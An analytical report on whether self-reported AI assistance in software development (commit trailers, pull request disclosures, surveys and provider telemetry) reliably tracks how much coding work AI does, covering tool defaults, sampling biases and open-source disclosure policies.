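# Can self-reported AI assistance reliably track the automation of software work?

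## What is being measured, and what would make a measure reliable

Most published estimates of how much software work AI does rely on self-reports, in which a person, project or company describes its own AI use. These estimates vary widely. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) scanned 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software relies on most and found an explicit AI mark on 4.13% of commits from the first half of 2026. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026.

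Both kinds of figure can be true because they measure different things. The scan covers public projects, counts each saved change once, whatever its size, and detects AI only where someone recorded its use. Anthropic's figure covers the company's own code, counts lines, and uses internal records of which lines came from Claude. If a volunteer pastes an AI-written function into a public project without saying so, it adds nothing to the scan's 4.13%, but the same function at Anthropic might add fifty lines to the count behind the 80%. Some of the gap probably also reflects a real difference in AI use, since companies that build coding tools have good reason to use them heavily.

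A program consists largely of text files, which a team keeps in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes. A developer saves a set of changes to these files as a commit, which includes an author, a date and a short message. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, outsiders usually offer their commits to a project through a pull request. Other people read the proposed changes, ask for corrections, and either merge them into the main code or reject them.

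A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and completes software tasks over many steps. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot's agent. Anthropic reports that its staff copied short snippets from a chatbot until 2025, that agents then began to write and edit whole files, and that agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

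A commit can list an agent as its author, or it can list a person as the author and name the agent in a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) gives an example of each: a commit by Copilot in a Microsoft repository, and one that a developer co-authored with Claude in the browser-use project. Many commits that an agent helped to write don't name the agent in either place.

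### Five quantities

People who ask how much software work AI does may mean any of five things: whether anyone used AI at all, what share of the code AI wrote, what share of tasks it did without a human, how much time it saved, or how fast AI research is progressing.

Use is the easiest to establish and the least informative. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. That group included projects with a handful of agent commits and projects where agents contributed to most commits. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the estimate had risen to 22 to 29% by February 2026. The figure also depends heavily on whether one counts commits or repositories. In July 2026, marks appeared on 5.32% of the commits in the scan of critical packages, but in 15.4%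 of the repositories with any commits that month.

The AI code share is the fraction of code that someone attributes to AI, and it depends on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from late 2025, put the share at Anthropic closer to 50% for merged lines, and probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that staff ran once and threw away. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that agent-assisted commits are larger than those that people write alone, so agents probably account for a larger share of lines than of commits.

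AI can write a large share of the code while a person supervises every task. Google's 75% figure counts AI-written code that engineers approved. Anthropic's success rate for Claude Code on its staff's most open-ended problems comes closer to measuring work AI does without human help. That rate was 76% in May 2026, where success means that the agent finished without needing correction. However, a person still chose the problem, and another copy of Claude judged the result.

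Time saved depends on how long the same work would have taken without AI, which logs don't record. It is usually expressed as speed uplift, the time a set of tasks takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Value uplift compares the worth of what a person produces in a given time with and without AI. The two can differ because people choose different work once they have an agent, as some developers told METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, they had done. If an agent takes an hour to build a tool that would have taken a week by hand, but that nobody would have bothered to build without AI, the speed uplift is very large and the value uplift may be close to nothing.

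The pace of AI research is the quantity that the data measure least directly. It depends on how fast people code, but also on which experiments they choose, how long those experiments run and how much computing power the company owns.

A small example shows why none of these measures can replace another. A developer spends two hours of an eight-hour day typing 500 lines of code, and the other six reading, planning, testing and in meetings. Now an agent writes 400 of the lines. The developer types the other 100 in 24 minutes, which saves 96 minutes, but spends 48 minutes instructing the agent and checking its code, so the day is 48 minutes shorter. AI's code share is 80%, but the time saved is 10%, a speed uplift of 1.11x. The share of tasks done without a human is zero, because the developer read everything before merging it. If instructing and checking had taken two and a half hours, the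 code share would still be 80%, but the day would have been 54 minutes longer than before. If this developer works at an AI company and the team is waiting all week for a training run to finish, research has not sped up at all.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same gap in real firms. It studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. With agents, code review held back output because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

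Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has traced the whole chain for one company. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, a rise that Anthropic itself thinks "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, each weighted by the share of working time it took before AI:

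output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If coding took half of researchers' time (β = 0.5) and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher. The company's research pace rises by less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that raises the labour gain to the power 0.55, which turns 2.8x into about 1.8x. In the same quarter, one company could therefore have gains of 8x in code, 2.8x in output per researcher and 1.8x in research pace.

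Each step rests on a disputable assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. For example, AI may write wordier code. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a factor in the middle of that range would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. The eightfold rise also doesn't show how much faster coding itself has become. In a more general version of Kwa's model, it is consistent with a coding speedup of 23x if researchers now spend only 17% of their time on code, or 4.2x if they spend 95%.

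### Four instruments

Nearly all the self-reported evidence comes from four instruments:

- Voluntary disclosure is a contributor's own statement, often in a pull request, that AI helped with a piece of work.
- Commit trailers name an AI tool inside the commit's message, and many tools add the line unless the developer switches it off.
- Surveys ask developers or their managers to estimate how much they use AI, how much of their code it writes or how much time it saves them.
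- Provider telemetry is usage data that an AI tool or its maker records automatically, and from which the maker publishes totals.

Telemetry counts as self-report here because the company chooses which records to count, how to sort them and which results to publish, even though the log itself doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Outsiders generally cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic, for instance, has published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The log may be completely accurate, but Anthropic, which sells the tool, chose the sample and the categories and decided to publish the results. For this reason Redwood Research puts much more trust in precise figures in a company's formal safety documents than in what its chief executive says in an interview.

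### Level, trend and comparison

"Reliable" can mean three things. A source is reliable for a level if its number is close to the true one. It is reliable for a trend if its number rises and falls with the true one. It is reliable for comparisons if a group with a higher number really does have a higher true value. A source can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so calling surveys or trailers "biased" in general is not much use.

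Counts of marks understate the level of AI assistance. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* found marks on under 1% of roughly 24,000 commits in 15 important projects in the first half of 2026. It presented that figure as a floor because the data cannot identify code that a machine wrote and a person submitted as their own. The choice of projects also matters. When the scan of critical packages applied RedMonk's narrower rules to its own much larger sample, the figure was 3.57%. Looking for extra kinds of mark added only about half a percentage point.

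Surveys can instead overstate AI's share of the work. Respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. But everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the preceding year, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out, so the average excludes developers who don't use it. The same article warns against averaging Sonar's figure with Google's, since the two describe different people and code.

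Comparisons between groups can mislead when the groups differ in how visible their AI use is. Among the nine package collections with the most commits in the scan, NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET platform, had the highest share of marked commits, 6.84%. Without the repositories under Microsoft-related owners, its share drops to 0.88%, the lowest of the nine. Rankings of tools have a similar weakness. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the agent output that Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) could attribute on public GitHub, but agents that run in a terminal or on a provider's servers sign their work by default, while AI-assisted work done inside a code editor often carries only the developer's name.

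A source passes the trend test if its bias stays constant. Suppose the disclosure rate is 20%, meaning that developers mark one in five of the commits that AI helped them write. If AI helps write 20% of all commits, 4% of all commits will be marked. If AI's share doubles to 40%, 8% will be marked. Both figures are five times too low, but they correctly show that AI's share doubled. They understate the rise in percentage points, which is 20 rather than 4. Now suppose that AI's share stays at 20% and developers become twice as likely to mark its help. The marked share again rises from 4% to 8%, but only because of a change in habits or in a tool's default settings.

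The marks alone cannot show whether growth comes from tools that have started to sign their work or from people using agents more, and RedMonk acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two. The scan of critical packages provides a little more evidence. Its count jumped in February and March 2026 almost entirely because of Claude Code trailers, which went from 97 commits in December to 2,037 in March, while Copilot's went from 1 to 2. That makes a general shift towards disclosure unlikely. But some developers may have moved to Claude Code from a tool that leaves no signature, which would raise the count without any increase in AI use.

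Bias can also change over time in a way that hides growth. In August 2025, METR began a second trial that randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR expects this problem to worsen as the tools improve, so the results would capture less and less of a real increase in speedup. The share of code written by AI has a simpler limit, because it cannot exceed 100%. Anthropic's share had reached 90% by October 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's filing for a share sale. It can rise by only ten more percentage points, however much more of the work Claude takes over.

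A forecaster may still care more about the trend than the level, because forecasters usually want to know when use will reach some threshold. Suppose marked commits double every six months, but nobody knows whether developers mark one in five AI-assisted commits or one in ten. If that fraction is constant, not knowing it shifts the forecast by one doubling, or six months. A changing fraction causes a larger error, which grows the further ahead one forecasts. If real use doubles only once a year and more frequent marking accounts for the rest of the growth, a tenfold increase in use takes 40 months, not the 20 implied by the growth in marked commits.

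Commits signed by Claude Code rose from 0.7% of all public GitHub commits in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026, more than a sixfold increase, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). If users had also become twice as likely to leave the signature in place, the real rise would be a little over threefold. Checking this would require an estimate of how much of Claude Code's work was unsigned at both dates.

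## Commit trailers and other AI marks in public code

Most AI marks in public code are there because of a software setting, and the developer may never have thought about them. A coding agent with permission to save its own work runs the same commit command a person would use in Git, the program that records changes to a repository. The agent usually writes the commit message too, and can add a trailer to it. Cursor's agent does this with the commit command's --trailer option, as the company's staff explained on its forum in *--trailer in git commit messages can't be stopped*. If the developer instead checks the agent's changes and types the commit command by hand, nothing adds the trailer, and the commit looks like one made without AI. Robbes and colleagues, who searched GitHub projects for traces of agents, suspect that a sizeable share of developers work this way.

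An agent can also commit under its own account. Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, is the author of all its commits, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Since March 2026, these commits have also had a trailer that links to the agent's session log, so a reviewer can look up why it made a change.

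Cloud agents often open the pull request as well. Sometimes the only evidence of the agent is the account that opened it, a label, or the name of the branch (the separate line of development where the agent worked), so anyone who reads only the commits will miss it. Until June 2026, GitHub's automatically generated release notes listed such pull requests under Copilot's name alone. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced that the notes now name the developer who asked for the work "with" Copilot.

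Many projects also keep a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and analysed the instructions in 5,998 of them, about 26%. Such a file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which commits, if any, an agent helped with.

A search for only one of these traces can miss nearly all of an agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for several kinds in an archive of more than 180 million repositories. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3%) had Claude's own account as the author. Most of the rest had a mark in the commit message. Codex showed up almost entirely in pull requests. AIDev, a separate dataset that covers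 December 2024 to July 2025, contains 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus's commit search found only 843 Codex commits, and it identified only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had recorded Codex pull requests.

### What each tool marks by default

Claude Code adds its trailer unless the user switches it off. *Customizing Claude Code Commit Authorship with includeCoAuthoredBy* (Pawar, 2025) described this default in June 2025, and a guide on the blog VelvetShark described the same one in November 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic replaced the setting that controls the trailer, and the trailer now names the model, as in "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5". Claude Code also adds "Generated with Claude Code" to pull request descriptions by default, according to a copy of its settings documentation by brewpirate. A new default therefore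 can't explain why Claude Code's marks multiplied in early 2026. Either people used it for more of their work, or they let it make more of the commits itself, or fewer of them switched the trailer off.

Codex has the opposite default. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics* listed Codex's feature for making commits and adding trailers as experimental and off. Users who turn it on get a trailer naming Codex, which they can blank out, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. The work Codex does on a developer's own computer is therefore mostly invisible in public code, while pull requests from its cloud service are much easier to find.

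Almost no commits made with Cursor carried its mark before February 2026, according to Amplifying. Cursor then added a co-author trailer by default for everyone, and users objected in a forum thread called *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*. One expected to spend an evening amending old commits by hand to remove the trailer. By early March, the mark had changed to a line reading "Made-with: Cursor", and users in another thread, *Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer*, were asking how to get rid of it. One reported that the line still appeared after they had switched it off.

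Cursor's staff described the new rules in *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*. Agents in the editor or the terminal added "Made-with: Cursor", which users could turn off. Cloud agents added "Co-authored-by: Cursor", which users could not turn off at the time. By the middle of the year, the cloud agents were committing under their own name and listing the user as co-author, as a staff member explained in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*.

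A search for "Co-authored-by: Cursor" would probably have shown a spike in early 2026 and then a fall, even if Cursor use had not changed. Amplifying attributes roughly a million commits a month to Cursor through the spring under one format, and 250,000 to 350,000 a week, or 1.1 to 1.5 million a month, under a later one. Anyone who counted only the first format would have seen Cursor's commits collapse while its total of marked commits held steady or grew. The initial rise is weak evidence that more people were using Cursor, because it coincides with the change of default. Nesbitt's (2026) scan of critical packages found one Cursor co-author trailer in December 2025 and 48 in March 2026.

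Copilot's cloud agent signs all its commits, but the older and more widespread form of Copilot, which suggests code inside an editor, normally leaves no trace in the commit. Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot instruction files in 92,276 projects in their December 2024 data and classed Copilot as a "silent" tool because it left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

In March 2026 Microsoft added a setting to VS Code, its code editor, that puts a Copilot co-author trailer on commits containing AI-generated code. The setting, git.addAICoAuthor, was off by default. On 16 April the VS Code team merged a change that switched the default from "off" to "all" without a release note, according to the news site It's FOSS. Developers then found the trailer on commits they had written entirely by themselves, some with Copilot disabled, and Microsoft soon reversed the change.

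This fault recorded AI use that hadn't happened, whereas nearly all the others in these data lead to undercounting. It probably had little effect on Nesbitt's scan. He found 4,857 mentions of Copilot over the year and 4,613 commits with Copilot's agent as the author. That leaves about 240 mentions that could have come from VS Code, among more than 17,000 marked commits.

### The main counts

The best-known counts differ in what they sample and what they accept as a mark.

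| Count | Sample | Marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbes and colleagues | 128,018 active GitHub projects, to February 2026 | Agent files, commit authors and trailers, branch names, labels | 22.20% to 28.66% of projects |
| RedMonk | 15 widely used projects, first half of 2026 | Agent as author, or AI co-author | Under 1% of commits |
| Nesbitt | 5,682 repositories behind critical packages | The same two, plus "Assisted-by" trailers and lines specific to one tool | 0.48% of commits in August 2025, 5.32% in July 2026 |
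| AI Focus | Public commits on GitHub | Commits attributed to Claude Code | 0.7% in late September 2025, 4.5% in mid-March 2026 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | 315,426 projects with at least one marked commit | Agent accounts, commit messages, author names | 1.6% of commits in December 2025, 6.7% in March 2026 |

The lower figure from Robbes and colleagues is a plain count. They took projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and some activity in the previous three months. Of these, 15,467 had an agent's file or an instruction to Git to leave such a file out of the repository. Another 12,951 had neither but had at least one AI-assisted commit, for a total of 28,418 projects, or 22.20%.

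The upper figure adds a guess at the number of projects that use agents without leaving any trace. Among the projects with files, only 61.03% also had AI-assisted commits that the search could detect. If the search detects the same proportion of agent users among projects without files, then the 12,951 it found there represent a larger group:

12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding these to the 15,467 gives 28.66%. Other samples have a similar overlap. Khosravani and Mockus found marked commits in 63.6% of projects with a Claude configuration file, and Nesbitt found them in 228 of 353 repositories with instruction files (65%). But all of these percentages come from projects with a visible trace of their agent files. Developers who keep such files private may also be more likely to switch off the trailer, in which case even 28.66% would be too low. The lower figure may also be too high as a measure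 of current use, since some projects presumably added a file, tried an agent and gave up on it.

False alarms are a smaller problem. Robbes and colleagues checked 399 flagged commits by hand and judged 8 to be clear errors and another 19 to be borderline.

Most of the gap between RedMonk's result and Nesbitt's comes from the choice of projects. Nesbitt ran his own scanner on RedMonk's fifteen projects, using only RedMonk's two kinds of mark, and found 94 marked commits among 17,323, or 0.54%. Including all the kinds of mark he used raised this to 1.05%, still far below the 4.13% he found in his own sample over the same six months. RedMonk favoured projects written in C, an old language common in basic infrastructure, while Nesbitt's sample included many smaller, newer and company-run repositories.

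Searching for more kinds of mark can still greatly change the count for a single project. In go-git, a Git implementation written in Go, Nesbitt found 269 marked commits, and RedMonk's rules would have matched 12 of them. Most of the others used "Assisted-by", the form the Linux kernel project now recommends.

Nesbitt's series rose elevenfold in a year, but most of the rise came early. It passed 3% in February and 5% in March, then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32% until July. Extrapolating from the first eight months would have given several more doublings by the summer. Almost all the growth came from commits where a person is the author and declares AI's help, which rose from 0.08% to 4.92% of the total. Commits with an agent as the author began the year at 0.40%, peaked at 1.33% and ended at 0.41%. Ten repositories account for 40.8% of the marked commits, and a hundred for 84.9%, so the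 series could move noticeably if one of the ten adopted or dropped a rule about trailers.

Figures for all of GitHub avoid the problem of choosing projects. AI Focus reports about 180,000 Claude Code commits out of 27.7 million public commits in the week of 29 September 2025, and 2.6 million out of 57.8 million in the week of 16 March 2026. The number of marked commits grew about fourteenfold, but their share grew less than sevenfold because the total doubled. Agents probably caused part of that doubling. Some of the extra commits would have been made with AI but carried no mark, which would have held down the marked share.

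Khosravani and Mockus report a higher share because they left out projects without any marked commits, so their 6.7% is not an estimate for public code as a whole. Their data cover a much larger set of projects than Nesbitt's scan and also show a steep rise between December and March. Both series depend heavily on Claude Code's marks, which make up 57% of the tool names in Nesbitt's data and half of the marked commits in Khosravani and Mockus's latest data. The agreement between them is therefore limited evidence of a wider rise, because both would change if Claude Code's users changed how often they left the trailer in place.

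### Why projects, commits and tools give different pictures

A project counts as an adopter after a single AI mark, so the share of projects counted as adopters is nearly always higher than the share of commits that carry marks. If each commit has an independent 1% chance of carrying a mark, a project with 100 commits has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of having at least one marked commit. In practice, marks cluster in a few projects, which makes the gap smaller, but it remains large.

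Robbes and colleagues find that in the median project with AI-assisted commits, these make up 6.7% of all commits since the project adopted an agent. The share is below 2.3% in a quarter of these projects and above 18.6% in another quarter. Their figure of 22% of projects adopting agents is therefore compatible with the 4 or 5% of commits that others have found to be AI-assisted. They also continue to count a project as an adopter if it stops using agents, whereas a monthly share of commits can fall again.

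The two rates measure different things, and neither is more correct. The project rate is closer to a measure of how many teams have tried an agent, so it will flatten as fewer projects are left to try one. The commit rate can keep rising long after most projects have tried an agent, because it is closer to a measure of how much work agents do.

Different defaults can also distort a ranking of tools. If two agents each do half of all AI-assisted work, and users of the first leave its mark on 80% of their commits while users of the second do so on 5%, the first will appear to do 94% of the work. Claude Code's lead over Codex in commits partly reflects such a difference. By Amplifying's count of pull requests opened by each agent since launch, Codex leads with 5.1 million to Claude Code's 4.2 million, although Claude Code now opens far more each week. Counting commits also clearly favours tools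 that save their work often. Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt, and Amplifying's figures work out at 45 marked commits for each Claude Code pull request, against 1.2 for Jules, Google's cloud agent, although Amplifying considers the Claude Code pull request count the least certain of these figures.

The kind of work agents seem to do also depends on where researchers look. Devin, an agent from Cognition, leaves marks in both commits and pull requests, so Khosravani and Mockus could compare the two. Among those whose titles or messages named a type of work, new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. The samples came from different repositories, but they think the reversal is too large to be an accident of sampling. A researcher with only one of the two datasets could have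 concluded that Devin mostly builds features or that it mostly fixes bugs.

### From marked share to true share

If marks appear only on commits that AI really helped with, then

marked share = true AI share × disclosure rate

Dividing the marked share by the disclosure rate gives the true share. Nobody has measured the disclosure rate for Nesbitt's sample, so the rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the estimated true share depends on them. Every row uses the same marked shares, 0.48% in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026.

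| Assumed disclosure rate | True share, August 2025 | True share, July 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 2.4% | 26.6% | 11-fold |
| Rises from 20% to 60% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 3.7-fold |
| Falls from 60% to 20% | 0.8% | 26.6% | 33-fold |

The same marks are thus consistent with true growth of less than fourfold or more than thirtyfold. Because the disclosure rate can't exceed 100%, the marks imply that AI helped with at least 5.32% of the commits in July, unless many of them are false. But they don't establish a minimum for growth. If the disclosure rate had risen elevenfold, say from 5% to 55%, the true share would hardly have changed.

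A change that large seems unlikely, given that Claude Code accounts for most of the rise and was already adding its trailer by default. But the disclosure rate can rise a good deal without anyone touching a setting, because it is an average across tools. Suppose, again only for illustration, that users of Claude Code mark 80% of their AI-assisted commits and everyone else marks 5%. If Claude Code does 10% of the AI-assisted work, the overall disclosure rate is 12.5%:

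0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5%

If Claude Code's share of the work then grows to 50%, the overall rate becomes 42.5%, which is 3.4 times as high. The marked share would rise by the same factor, even if developers used no more AI than before. This is probably the most serious alternative explanation for the jump in early 2026, and counts of marks can't rule it out.

The formula needs another term when some marks are false:

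marked share = true share × disclosure rate + unassisted share × false-mark rate

False marks distort the count most when real ones are rare. Suppose AI helps with 10% of commits and developers mark 30% of those, so 3% of all commits carry real marks. If a faulty editor setting also marks 1% of the commits made without AI, it adds 0.9 percentage points, which inflates the total by 30%.

The overlap of 61 to 65% between files and commits is a share of projects, and a project counts towards it with just one marked commit, even if its developers left a thousand other AI-assisted commits unmarked. The disclosure rate per commit could therefore be far lower. A better estimate would need another way to recognise AI-assisted commits, such as a classifier that examines the code itself, and data from more than one date.

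Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by following one tool whose default has stayed the same. Claude Code's trailer is the best candidate, since it was on by default throughout the period of fastest growth. The count still covers only one company's product and depends on how many users opt out. But it is better evidence of a trend than a total that combines Claude Code with Cursor, whose users went from signing almost no commits to signing a million a month after a change in the software.

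### Private code, squash merges and broken searches

All these counts cover public code, which is probably a small part of the total. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes GitHub as reporting 7.38 billion commits a month in 2026. That is nearly thirty times the public rate implied by AI Focus, which reports 57.8 million public commits for one week in March, or about 250 million a month. The two figures may refer to different months, and GitHub's total was rising fast, but growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Private repositories probably account for much of it. Robbes and colleagues think AI use is likely higher in industry than in open source, because agents are expensive and employers often pay for them. If so, public marks understate AI's share of software work even if every public developer leaves the trailer on.

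Marks can also disappear when a project accepts a change. Many projects use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one new commit. If an agent made nine marked commits and a person made one, the main history may end up with one commit and no trailer. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near absence of Codex and Cursor from their commit data to squash merges.

Researchers can recover some of this work by tracing a squashed commit back to its pull request, as Robbes and colleagues did. But this can overcount AI work, because they had to label the whole combined commit as AI-assisted even if an agent had made only part of it. Similarly, when a pull request appeared to come from an agent that doesn't sign commits, they attributed all of the author's commits in it to AI, including any the developer had added by hand afterwards.

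Searches for AI marks can miss commits or match the wrong ones. Khosravani and Mockus first searched their autumn 2025 data for Replit's work using the phrase "Generated by Replit", and found four commits. When they added another trailer that Replit uses, they found 312,705. They also checked samples by hand. Every sampled commit from an agent's own account was correctly identified, but for commits with a matching phrase in the message, the share was only 75% in the autumn 2025 data and 90.5% in the data up to April 2026. Searches by author name also matched some people named Claude.

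Live counts have failed in ways that look like changes in the market. Amplifying's December 2026 edition shows Copilot's agent with 170 pull requests in the latest week, down 99% in four weeks, and Jules with 9, down almost 100%. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real because it identifies the agent by its exact account. But two products from rival companies are unlikely to lose nearly all their users in the same month, and a change in how GitHub or the tracker identifies them seems a more likely cause. Codex also briefly seemed to vanish in November 2025, when one of the signals Amplifying relied on stopped working. Use of Copilot's agent probably did decline somewhat, since Nesbitt found that its commits fell from 745 in March to 208 in July, but that drop is much smaller than 99%.

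Even an authentic mark reveals little about how much AI did. Warrick (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 commit, with Claude as co-author, that only changes a program's version number from 1.0.4 to 1.0.5, in four places across two files. The same trailer could appear on a feature that an agent designed, wrote and tested without supervision, or on one that the user planned in detail and then largely rewrote.

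Weighting commits by size would create a different distortion. Robbes and colleagues randomly sampled 790 Claude Code commits and found a median of 70 added lines but an average of 3,743, because a few commits were enormous. The largest added 1.6 million lines. A line count would mostly reflect those few commits, and files that large are often data or generated output that nobody would have typed by hand.

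## Why developers hide or exaggerate AI use

Default settings produce most marks of AI use, but developers can delete a commit trailer, add one by hand, or mention AI in a pull request description. Their choice depends partly on the project's rules and partly on how they expect others to react.

Few popular open-source projects seem to have a written rule about AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for policies on AI contributions and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel. Of these 281 policies, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 46.6% contain no guidance on disclosure, and 4.6% explicitly make disclosure optional. The 137 that require disclosure amount to fewer than 7% of all the projects in the search.

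Even where disclosure is compulsory, contributors often have to decide for themselves which AI use to disclose. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, noted that some projects want disclosure only when AI's part was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", without defining these words. The study's own classification is also a little loose, since the 51% of policies it counts as requiring disclosure include Electron's, which only "encourages" it.

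Many of the rules also call for disclosure in places that commit scans don't read. Of the locations named in the 281 policies, 64.7% are pull request descriptions and only 26.7% are commit messages. A contributor can therefore follow the rule fully and still leave commits that don't mention AI.

Some projects' instruction files for coding agents include rules on AI attribution. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of these files, finds that rules about commit messages forbid AI attribution about twice as often as they require it. The reverse is true of rules about pull requests, which mostly come from different projects.

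| Rule | Percentage | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors must disclose AI use | 48.8% | 281 AI policies |
| No guidance on disclosure | 46.6% | 281 AI policies |
| Contributors need not disclose AI use | 4.6% | 281 AI policies |
| Commit messages must not credit AI | 7.4% | Instruction files with a rule on commit messages |
| Commit messages must credit AI | 3.5% | Instruction files with a rule on commit messages |
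| Pull requests must disclose AI use | 5.7% | Instruction files with a rule on pull request descriptions |
| Pull requests must not disclose AI use | 1.9% | Instruction files with a rule on pull request descriptions |

The last four figures are less certain than the first three because a language model sorted the rules and nobody corrected its errors. They also describe few projects. Only 59 repositories, about 1% of those with instruction files, require AI attribution in commit messages.

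Projects can allow AI use while banning attribution to it. Requests, a Python library, accepts AI-assisted work, but contributors must remove any AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". The Linux kernel project recently stopped asking contributors to name the model they used, to avoid giving software companies free advertising. Two projects that use AI equally can therefore leave very different traces of it, according to the census.

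### What contributors disclose

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted disclosures of AI use in 11 quantum computing software projects and 8 mainstream scientific Python projects. Between January and September 2026, contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests in the median quantum project and 4.56% in the median mainstream one.

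Pull request templates may explain much of the tenfold gap in disclosed AI use between mainstream and quantum projects, so the gap does not show that mainstream developers use AI ten times as much. All eight mainstream projects have a template, a form for contributors to fill in, that asks about AI, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. Commits have no template, and their medians are 0.57% and 1.54%, a gap of less than threefold. That smaller gap fits this explanation, although the commit search looked only at attribution lines and ignored disclosures in ordinary prose.

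Both groups probably disclose only a small part of their AI use. Unitary Foundation, where many of the study's authors work, surveyed people in quantum open-source software, and 715 of the 917 who answered the question (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. Those tasks include reading papers and learning concepts, so the survey doesn't imply that AI helped with 78% of pull requests, but such widespread use is hard to reconcile with disclosure on one pull request in 230.

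A single person can also determine a project's disclosure rate. In one of the mainstream projects, half of the commits in 2026 carry a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing commits in the project's history. Assuming that maintainer wrote the same share of the 2026 disclosures, the project's rate for the year would have been below 2% if they had switched the trailer off, even if everyone's AI use had stayed the same.

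Disclosure was even rarer before agents were widely used. In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) sampled 14,785 established projects in February 2024 and searched their commit messages, code comments and documentation for mentions of ChatGPT and Copilot. After discarding irrelevant matches by hand, they had 1,292 mentions in 156 projects, about 1% of the sample. A thousand of those mentions came from one project, whose developers had reused pull request descriptions written by Copilot as commit messages.

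Two years later, Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 22% of projects. Use has certainly grown a great deal since early 2024, but the two figures can't show by how much. The later search covered many more tools and counted configuration files and automatic trailers, whereas most of the 2024 mentions outside that one project were notes developers had chosen to write.

### Reasons to hide AI use

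The simplest reason to hide AI use is that the project would otherwise reject the work. Of the 281 policies, 42 forbid AI-generated code. Under such a policy, a contributor who has already used AI can either drop the contribution or hide the AI use.

Disclosure can be risky even where AI is permitted. Many maintainers are tired of "AI slop", low-quality contributions that people produce in bulk with AI. Hora and colleagues found 91 provisions for closing such pull requests with little or no review and 39 for banning their submitters. The type checker Mypy closes pull requests from new contributors if an AI wrote most of the content with little human input. Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit bad AI work on a public list that other projects can use. Most of these rules target poor work, so a careful contributor should have little to fear. But a newcomer may doubt that an overworked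 volunteer will read far enough to see that the work is careful.

Disclosure can also invite more questions. After a 2026 hackathon for quantum software, maintainers told Li and colleagues that they had spent time working out how contributors had used AI, even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable. In this small survey, five of ten maintainers reported more work than they had expected.

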